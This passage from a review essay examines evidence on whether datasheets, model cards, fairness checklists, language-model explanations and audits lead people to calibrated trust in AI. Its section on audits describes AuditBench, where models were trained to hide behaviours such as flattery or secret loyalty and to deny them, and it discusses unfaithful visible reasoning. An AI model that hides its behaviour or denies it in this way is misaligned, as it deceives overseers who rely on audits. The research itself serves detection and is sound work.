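Boyd concluded that engineers with datasheets noticed issues more often and at earlier stages (as listed in the table). Boyd did not report how many minutes engineers took to notice an issue, because it was often unclear when a passing remark had become a concern.

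The result is promising but weak. If datasheets made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 about one time in five. The groups were almost equal on the most common issue, biased training data, which five people with a datasheet and four without one mentioned while they worked. Boyd acknowledges that people without a datasheet may have noticed problems but not thought them relevant enough to say aloud.

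There is better evidence that the datasheet itself prompted some of the concerns. Ten of the 11 people who had one opened it on their own, although three complained about its length and put it aside for a while. Of the seven who raised an issue while working, four first did so while reading the datasheet. Two of them objected when they reached the answer about consent. The other two thought of bias while reading where the pictures came from and how the creators had selected them, so plain facts about data can lead engineers to notice an ethical problem.

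One engineer joked through most of the datasheet and repeatedly said that they didn't care about the details. Then they read that nobody had analysed how the data might affect the people in it, and said that they were starting to feel uncomfortable. Another engineer was slightly reassured that a datasheet existed, since this suggested that somebody had already discussed the concerns. This engineer still read it critically, but a less careful reader might have accepted the reassurance without doing so.

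Participants' plans for what to do next varied widely. Four participants, all with a datasheet, suggested replacing the photographs with a different dataset. Someone without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Many people worried about privacy or consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. To correct the bias, some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, while others wanted equal numbers from each group. One person without a datasheet planned to darken the skin of white people in the existing pictures. An engineer with a datasheet considered the same idea but rejected it because facial features differ too.

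The experiment cannot show whether datasheets lead to calibrated trust, because every participant received a flawed dataset. Boyd would have needed a second, sound dataset to find out whether engineers with a datasheet could tell the two apart.

Boyd also wrote the datasheet and disclosed two of the problems in it. The answers from Heger's participants suggest that many real authors would have left them out. The sessions took place during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was widely in the news, and this may have helped both groups notice issues. The interview questions also helped. All 12 people without a datasheet eventually named at least one issue, eight of them only after Boyd began asking questions.

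### Telling people about a model's limitations

Boyd, Heger, Crisan and Fischer and their colleagues did not compare practitioners' trust in a model with how well it performed. Ventura and colleagues made this comparison in October 2025 with 418 lay people in the UK, who judged an AI that checks pictures of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer.

Each participant saw 15 cases. Each case showed the picture, the AI's melanoma score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. It also showed a reliability score, which reflected how similar the picture was to the AI's training data. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy, all on scales from 0 to 100. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy over the 15 cases could earn a £1.50 bonus, which encouraged accurate estimates without rewarding high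 or low trust ratings.

Before the task, Ventura and colleagues randomly divided participants into five groups and gave each group different information. The trust figures in the table combine the ratings of trust and trustworthiness.

| Group | What participants saw beforehand | Average trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions | 67 |
| Positive examples | Two predictions about which the AI was confident | 70 |
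| Negative examples | Two predictions about which the AI was unsure | 71 |
| Full disclosure | One prediction of each kind | 71 |
| Limitations | One prediction of each kind, and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result | 73 |

People in the limitations group, who learned most about the AI's weaknesses, trusted it most. Their trust was six points higher than the low-information group's, a statistically significant difference, and they also estimated the AI's accuracy about six points higher. They may have taken openness as a sign of a careful developer, though the experiment did not test this. They also saw examples that the low-information group did not, so the warning may not have caused the gap. Comparing the limitations group with the full-disclosure group isolates the warning's effect, and that gap was only about two points,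 which could be due to chance.

Higher trust can still be better calibrated if people trusted the AI too little to begin with. Ventura and colleagues therefore calculated how far each person's ratings were from six measures of the AI's performance, including its overall accuracy, its accuracy on the 15 cases and the share of melanomas it caught. The limitations group differed significantly from the low-information group on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues regard this as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations would calibrate trust best.

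The support is thin because the result depends on which measure of performance is the right standard for trust. Measured against accuracy on the cases people had seen, which is the most obvious standard, average trust was not reliably too high or too low in any of the five groups. By that standard, people who had received the least information did not need the warning. Ventura and colleagues caution that even this match between trust and accuracy may be a coincidence.

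The main analysis compared each person's average rating with the AI's overall performance, so it also does not show whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. Someone who gave every prediction the same rating could still have an average that matched the AI's performance.

Ventura and colleagues used five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set of cases and the information people received beforehand affected trust ratings almost equally, explaining about 6% and 5% of the variation. The difference was much larger for calibration, measured as how far trust was from performance. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in calibration and the information only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered more than the information, but part of the difference in calibration is built into the calculation.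 If everyone rates their trust at 70, and the AI is right 70% of the time in one set and 50% in another, the set explains all the variation in calibration even though everyone's trust is the same.

Ventura and colleagues also predicted that calibration would improve with experience, but found no evidence that it did. Participants had little chance to learn, because they could see when the AI was unsure but nobody told them the correct diagnoses. The researchers also could not get reliable results from their statistical models of how calibration changed over the 15 cases, so the prediction remains largely untested.

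A data scientist who reads a similar warning on a model card is much better placed than these participants to test it. They can rotate or brighten some pictures, run the model again and count how often the answer changes. They can also compare the model's predictions with known diagnoses. Disclosure may therefore do more for practitioners than it did for lay people, but only if the warning is specific enough to test and they take the time to test it.

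## Whether checklists lead to checking or to box-ticking

People design AI checklists so that teams don't skip important checks. Whether a completed checklist deserves trust depends on the work the team did before ticking each box, and a ticked box looks the same whether or not they did it.

### How a checklist is supposed to work

Pilots and surgeons use checklists mainly as memory aids. A checklist can likewise remind a data scientist with a deadline to test a model on different groups of people. It can also force a pause at a fixed moment, such as the week before launch, when the model is still easy to change. It gives a worried employee grounds to speak up, because raising an item on an official list is less awkward than raising a personal objection. The written answers also leave a record for anyone who later investigates why the model failed.

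DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* describes Deon, a free tool that adds 21 questions to a project's files with a single command. The questions cover data collection through deployment. The table paraphrases three of them and gives invented answers for the model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.

| Deon item | Empty answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Have we ensured that the model does not rely on unfairly discriminatory variables, or on proxies for them? | "Yes. We removed sex and race." | "No. We removed sex, but the relationship column still includes 'husband' and 'wife'. We have not solved this." |
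| Have we tested the results for fairness across affected groups? | "Yes. Accuracy is 92.7% for women." | "Yes. For women, the model is only about four points better than always answering 'below $50,000'. It misses many high-earning women, and we have told the client." |
| Can we turn off or roll back the model if necessary? | "Yes." | "Yes. In a test on Tuesday, an engineer restored the old model in 12 minutes. Nobody can do this at weekends yet." |

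The second and third empty answers could be true, and many practitioners would give the first in good faith. The honest answers are more useful because a colleague can check them and see what the team has not yet done.

DrivenData intends the questions in its Deon checklist to start discussions among people who take ethics seriously, and it recommends that teams record their decisions. However, three of the 21 questions ask only whether the team has "considered" something, so a team can truthfully tick them after a minute's thought. Any team can also copy a Deon badge into its project's documentation, however little work it put into its answers.

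### What practitioners wanted and feared

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people about their current work, then held workshops in which 38 people suggested changes to a draft and marked the items that would be easy or hard to carry out. The final checklist covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it after launch.

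Most of the practitioners' companies had no formal process for fairness. Teams learned of problems when an engineer happened to notice one or when colleagues who sat near each other started talking. People who raised concerns risked a reputation for slowing everyone down. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set time to raise concerns. Several practitioners hoped a checklist would work like the "big red button" in software security, which lets anyone stop a release without being labelled a troublemaker.

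The practitioners wanted the checklist items to fall at moments when their teams already paused, and they wanted templates with an example or two filled in. They expected that asking the people affected by a system for their views and monitoring fairness after launch would be especially hard. Teams that tracked revenue and speed after launch typically did not track fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand.

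Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, but several feared that teams would treat it as proof of fairness. One recalled that people had ticked off every item on software security checklists and assumed they were safe, but "they were not good." Another warned that teams could easily game any item with a numerical target. A third said product managers' rewards encouraged them to look as if they had done the right thing.

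Madaio and colleagues therefore set no numerical targets and used open instructions such as "scrutinize". This makes the checklist harder to game, but it's also harder to tell when a team has finished an item, because a team could scrutinize a dataset for five minutes or for a month.

In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations about adapting the checklist to their own work. Three had already used it, and one had used Deon. Many were unsure who should decide whether a team had completed an item, and several wondered whether somebody should have to approve the answers. They usually expected a product or project manager to adapt the checklist, with data scientists helping to judge which items applied.

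Adapting a checklist can also remove important items. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that shortened a documentation template to suit one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The missing sections turned out to be crucial for the second dataset.

The practitioner who had used Deon, a manager, gave the best example of a checklist leading to real thought. The manager's team discussed the questions at the start of each project, including whether the model should use race or gender. On one project, it kept both because it needed them to measure how the model's effects differed between groups. When the question came up again, the manager could point back to that discussion. This is only one manager's account, but it describes a decision and the reason for it, which a tick would not have recorded.

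### Lessons from aviation and surgery

The 48 practitioners said that a checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority. One had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but now such problems would "definitely block shipping". A product manager suggested that a vice-president review each manager's fairness rating (red, yellow or green) every quarter. This would give managers a reason to act on fairness, but it could also encourage them to report green when problems remained.

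Madaio and colleagues found support for this view in aviation. Checklists were already common in the 1980s, when pilots' misuse of them contributed to several airline crashes. Pilots skipped or bundled items when they thought another check covered the same thing, and so missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Researchers concluded that the list itself was only the most visible part of the problem.

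Surgeons initially refused to use checklists. Early studies then reported successes, and nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen to them. Many other studies have found that the benefit depends on the hospital's culture, the staff's motivation and how well the checklist fits their work.

Surgical checklists are only loosely comparable to AI checklists, because a surgical team can confirm many items on the spot, while people disagree about what would make a model fair. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better comparison. Engineers use checklists to ensure that the right people have met and discussed risks, including those nobody could have listed in advance. But there is little research on whether engineering checklists work, and less than there is on surgical ones.

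### What people do when time is short

Fairness toolkits are software packages that measure differences in how a model treats groups and offer methods for reducing them. They should make it easier to answer a checklist honestly, since a team can run a test instead of just discussing one. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 for the first time. The task was to predict pupils' results so that teachers could decide who needed extra tutoring.

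Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and most of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features. None of those who did so considered whether other features might act as proxies, so they would have sincerely given the empty answer to the first Deon question in the table.

The toolkits also influenced which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants had started by predicting a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. One switched so they could follow an example notebook. Most participants then copied code from tutorials, and only one tried to work out what their choice of fairness measure or sensitive features might imply.

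The session lasted an hour, which encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. Deng and colleagues also ran a survey. Of 24 respondents, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. The study had no group without a toolkit, so it cannot show whether the toolkits made people's decisions better or worse.

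Toolkits also do little to help people with non-technical problems at work. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, including Deon and Fairlearn. They counted worksheets, cards and checklists as toolkits, as well as software. Most presented ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even when they described fairness as a social problem. Many told teams to consult the people a system would affect, but gave little guidance on how to find them or what to do with their answers.

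The toolkits were even less help to an employee whose manager wanted to launch despite a problem. Their designers mostly assumed that a data scientist who finds a problem has the power to fix it. Wong and colleagues studied what the toolkits contain, not how people use them, but the 48 practitioners described lacking this power.

Practitioners may also have little to gain from answering a checklist thoughtfully. For *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) interviewed 22 people in ten countries who build machine-learning systems. Seven said that practitioners often have no incentive to engage with the critical questions on checklists. A data scientist at a consultancy said of fairness in general, "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it."

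Seventeen of the 22 said that their bosses were not available to hear about technical choices that could affect fairness. One senior data scientist used SHAP to explain how an assumption about the data might affect some predictions, but colleagues were not interested as long as the model performed well and "SHAP produced good plots". If nobody reads the answers on a checklist, people get no reward for the extra work of answering honestly. Making the checklist compulsory doesn't give them a reason to think about their answers, because they can comply just by filling it in.

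### Prompts inside the notebook

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tried to make good documentation easier by putting prompts where data scientists already work. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel beside the notebook that lists the sections of a model card, with a short description of each and links to good examples. It warns authors about empty sections before they export the card, and it links parts of the card to the code they describe.

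Sixteen people took part, and the researchers randomly gave half of them DocML. All had shared a model before, but only five had used notebooks professionally. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted it in three places, and nobody told them about the contradictions. Participants spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and completing the card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card.

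| | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who added information about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| People who left the card and the notebook's own notes inconsistent in the first task | 2 | 6 |
| Planted contradictions corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

DocML users covered a wider range of topics but were no better at finding false statements. Both groups left more than half of the planted contradictions in place, so a later reader of either group's cards would still have been misled. The prompts reminded authors which topics to cover, but finding a contradiction required them to compare the card with the code. Links between the card and the code should have made the comparison easier, and most DocML users used them to navigate.

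The difference in ethics notes is also uncertain. If DocML had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Because of a technical fault, one of the three people who wrote about ethics could not use the tool until the end of the second task, so the prompts may have had little effect on their note.

Two of the three notes recorded that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third discussed the model's possible impact on two groups of people. Such notes could help someone decide whether to use the model. But Bhat and colleagues only compared what people wrote and how they worked. They did not measure whether people chose the better model or changed one because of an ethical concern. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that prompts broaden documentation, and it gives no evidence that they improve judgement.

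The DocML study may also underestimate the effect of the prompts. The researchers told both groups about model cards just beforehand, so the people without DocML had a reminder too. In ordinary work, where months may pass without a reminder, a permanent panel could make more difference, though people could also stop noticing it.

### Does a completed checklist create false assurance?

A checklist creates false assurance if somebody ticks a box without doing the work and somebody else trusts the model more because of the tick. Practitioners clearly believe that people tick boxes without doing the work, but the evidence that those ticks increase anyone's trust is mostly opinion.

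In the 2024 interviews, a policy adviser thought a checklist could make people who join a project midway "confident that some level of work has already happened". The adviser meant this as an advantage, but the newcomers' confidence would be misplaced if the team had only ticked the boxes. The adviser had never used a checklist and was describing what might happen. In one actual case, from Boyd's experiment, an engineer was slightly reassured because a datasheet existed but still read it critically.

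Research conferences have much more data, because they have required thousands of authors to complete checklists on the reproducibility of their results. The rules make it easy to give empty answers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes a checklist for natural language processing conferences that required authors to state whether their paper included certain information, such as the number of parameters in each model. Authors did not have to include the information, and their answers were self-reported.

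NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has stricter rules. According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), organisers reject papers without a checklist, and authors must justify every answer in one or two sentences. Even so, "NA" can mean either that a question does not apply, which is harmless, or that the information is not available, which is worrying. The written justification has to make clear which one the authors mean.

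*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when the NeurIPS 2019 organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper, only 34% said yes. This is mild evidence against widespread false assurance, since reviewers who find the answers useless are unlikely to base much confidence on them. It is also a poor result for the checklist, because reviewers who ignore the answers gain nothing from the honest ones.

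Other results from the same conference are harder to interpret. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) notes that papers with higher checklist scores got higher reproducibility ratings from reviewers and were more likely to be accepted. Careful researchers may have written better papers and completed more of the checklist, or completed checklists may have impressed reviewers whether or not the papers deserved it. To find out which, researchers would have to rerun the experiments and see whether the papers with high scores were easier to reproduce. Most research on checklists has instead measured how much authors report.

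*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist verifies "intention, not execution". Someone who invented their results could complete it as easily as an honest researcher. Automated checking does not solve this problem. At NeurIPS 2024, authors used a language model to compare their checklist answers with their papers, but it could confirm only that a paper claimed to report error bars, not that the error bars were right. The argument shows that a paper with a completed checklist can still report false results, but not how often this happens or how many reviewers the checklist misleads.

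The paper also cites a survey of 400 AI papers, none of which documented everything needed to reproduce the work. The survey is good evidence of poor reporting, but it provides little evidence of false assurance because it counted what was missing from the papers, not how much readers trusted them.

None of these studies measured false assurance directly. A study could do so by giving practitioners either a sound model or a faulty one, with no checklist, a checklist with only ticked boxes, or a checklist with test results supporting each answer. If the ticked boxes alone made people more willing to deploy the faulty model, that would be false assurance. The test results should help people tell the two models apart.

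## Explanations of language models and the people who build with them

Filling in a checklist takes a team some effort, even if the answers are empty, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation of any answer in seconds with almost no human effort. SHAP calculates its values from a model's outputs by a fixed rule, but a written explanation does not have to mention what actually caused the answer.

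Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, describe a typical mistake. An analyst has a table of online orders and asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November customers sent back. The analyst wants the number of different products, which is two. The assistant counts units instead and answers five, with a tidy account of its steps. The analyst might look for reassurance in four kinds of evidence:

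| Evidence | What it can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons that come with the answer | Why the answer might be correct | What led the model to give it |
| Visible reasoning, the steps a model writes before it answers | A possible route to the answer | Influences that the model did not write down |
| Cited sources | Whether outside material agrees, if the reader opens it | Whether the model's answer depended on it |
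| Tools that read the model's internal activity | Concepts that seem to be active as the model processes the text | Whether those concepts caused the answer |

People often mistake the reasons a language model states for its answers for a record of how it works. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses showed, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached its answers, some because it wrote out steps and others because it cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

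### Written explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. To prepare Theta's explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, why the right answer to each question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT produced justifications for both. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

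| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so even without an explanation, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

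Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Part of that difference may be because careful people click more. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not guaranteed elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented.

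Whether explanations or sources are better depends on how often the AI is right. If the agreement rates in the table stayed the same, sources alone would produce more correct answers than explanations alone until the AI's accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, explanations alone would produce more, but only because they lead people to accept more of the AI's answers.

An explanation can help when it contains something the reader can check. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

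Readers have no such clue when the text leaves something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them GPT-4 plans from which the researchers had removed a key step. In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's plan. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see it or not, and seeing it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. People who used the AI's plans wrote more detailed plans of their own but missed key information.

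### How analysts check AI-written analyses

Gu and colleagues studied 22 people who worked at a large software company and had experience with data analysis. They checked analyses by ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs code. Eight of the ten analyses contained a mistake. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the data at each stage.

In 41 of 52 checks, participants started by looking at the steps the AI had taken, and some felt reassured when its method matched their own. They tended to look at the data only after something seemed wrong. That order is risky because a sensible method can give a wrong result on messy data. When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the AI missed those listed under the brand "Nivea Men". The filter for Nivea looked right in the steps, but one participant spotted the second brand in the data tables.

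Another participant used the AI's own explanation and code to work out what the result should look like. The result matched, so the participant accepted a wrong answer. The SHAP user in Kaur's 2020 study made a similar mistake by checking a chart against data that contained the same false ages.

Gu and colleagues' counts imply that in at least five of the 39 checks of a faulty analysis, participants noticed no problem, even though the tutorial had included an error to make participants wary. The researchers wanted to see how analysts work, so they had no comparison group that saw only the data or only the explanation.

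Looking at the data is also only a partial remedy, since *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that earlier studies describe inspection by eye both as a successful check and as a source of overconfidence. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) suggests that people who cannot program may find other formats easier to judge reliably than written explanations. One example is a spreadsheet that splits the AI's calculation into separate columns.

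### What developers believe and what researchers measure

Software developers show a similar weakness when they review code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and half of those in the test were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as often as guessing would. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

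Comments explaining the assertions had no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, yet more confident with poor comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99). Even an accurate comment on a wrong assertion only restates the mistake in plain English, so the reader still has to compare it with what the function should do.

Review of this quality is a weak safeguard. Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions and 50 are wrong. Programmers with the same error rates would reject about 25 of the wrong assertions and about 250 of the 950 correct ones. Most of the assertions they accepted would be correct because most were correct before the review.

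*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that fuller explanations raised trust among 34 participants. But the experiment did not compare correct and flawed recommendations, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

Developers also overrate code they themselves produce with AI. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave 72 people a Python task and ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Participants wrote at least five tests, confirmed that their code passed them, and predicted how it would do on 33 hidden tests. Those who wrote no specification, or only a basic one, overestimated their code's correctness by about 23 percentage points.

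Before asking for code, a third group had to write down details such as edge cases and things the program must never do. Their code failed 47% fewer hidden tests than code from people with no specification, and they judged it more cautiously. Onagh and Nayebi call this caution better calibration, but people who underrate good code are also miscalibrated, so the improvement in the code is the clearer benefit.

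In the best-known comparison of belief and performance, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and when AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

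That slowdown probably no longer holds. METR, the research organisation behind the experiment, began another in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026:

| Experiment | Developers | Time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
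| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A separate analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is slight evidence that developers can tell where AI will help, even if they misjudge how much.

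Developers now report much larger gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and reported in May 2026 that the median claim was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

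In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI had made them more productive, and computer logs showed that AI users typed more than non-users. But typing more code does not necessarily mean producing more of value, so the logs do not settle whether AI made developers more productive. The speed results have changed with newer models, while the evidence that developers misjudge correctness comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

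### Whether visible reasoning shows the basis of an answer

Researchers often test whether a model's visible reasoning is faithful by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, then removing it and asking again. If the answer changes, the hint affected it, and reasoning that never mentioned the hint was unfaithful. In these tests, researchers know what the reasoning should have mentioned, but planted hints are only one of many things that can sway a model.

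In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits change how often the behaviour occurs. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function in 26 of 30 responses when its inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

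The instructions that product builders write can lead a model to make things up. In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to models that reason visibly and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the reasoning. In some cases the reasoning was unfaithful, so a reader cannot rule out an influence just because the model never wrote it down. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often reasoning misleads, because the system searches for odd behaviour. Visible reasoning is still useful when it contains a wrong assumption or faulty step that the reader can spot.

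Training may make models' accounts of themselves more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved on new prompts and in tests with planted hints. Training models to explain their behaviour freely gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on a broader set of questions, so success with hints may not carry over to other questions.

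A developer who suspects that part of a prompt caused an answer can test this by changing that part and running the prompt repeatedly. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system cost about $1 to $2, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper AI investigator. Asking the model why it gave an answer is quicker, but the developer still has to check its explanation.

### Audits with planted behaviours

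Researchers can test auditing tools by training a model to behave badly and hide it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained each one to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then to deny it. An AI auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

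| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper AI that wrote many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper AI that got the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper AI that supplied the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

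The tools that raised the detection rate most worked by prompting the model in many different ways. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had learned from example conversations, average success stayed at about 34%. Tools that helped with models that were easy to audit often made the auditor do worse on harder ones.

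Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sometimes the auditor barely used the tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from a clue. Data scientists in Kaur's and Baghele's studies similarly saw a strange spike but did not investigate it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger auditor might use the tools better. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different task. Each AI read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, did not improve the estimates overall. The tools' output often mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour but almost never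 linked them. It made some estimates better and others worse.

These tests provide little evidence of whether auditors know when they are wrong. In AuditBench, an auditor could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, and its confidence did not affect its score. Every model had something to find, so an auditor had no chance to wrongly accuse a sound one. Karvonen and colleagues included false claims and asked for probabilities, but they scored how often the predictions were right and how well they ranked true claims above false ones. They did not measure whether claims given an 80% chance were true 80% of the time.

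*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a design that lets researchers count false alarms. GPT-6 Astra audits medical models by sending them invented patients and studying the predictions, without access to the models' internal workings. Each flawed model has a clean counterpart that responds in the same format, so the auditor must find the flaw in the predictions themselves. Researchers could measure the auditor's calibration directly by also asking how sure it is of each finding. The same design would work with human auditors, whom neither AuditBench nor Karvonen and colleagues tested.

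### What a system card lets a developer verify

AI laboratories publish system cards with new models, long reports on what a model can do, what risks it poses and how the laboratory tested it. A developer with access to the model can verify some of this by rerunning public benchmarks and repeating any test whose prompts and scoring rules the laboratory has published. They should also try the model on their own work, even if they believe the whole card, because a single line in their instructions can change how the model behaves, as the invented file name shows.

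Outsiders must take the laboratory's word for other claims. They usually cannot check what was in the training data, how earlier versions behaved or what happened in private tests. They also cannot repeat the laboratory's studies of the model's internal activity unless the weights are open. Even then, the audits above suggest that such studies may add little to careful questioning.

Productivity gains reported in staff surveys are a good example of a claim that outsiders cannot check. According to METR, the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported surveys of fewer than 20 people about how much AI had increased their productivity, and the card for Claude Mythos reported a poll of 130. A reader can accept that the staff gave these answers and still doubt that the gains were so large. METR suspects that people in such surveys count time saved on tasks they would never have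 attempted without AI, which inflates the estimate. It recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers. These changes would make the surveys more informative, but outsiders would still need records of the work to verify the gains.
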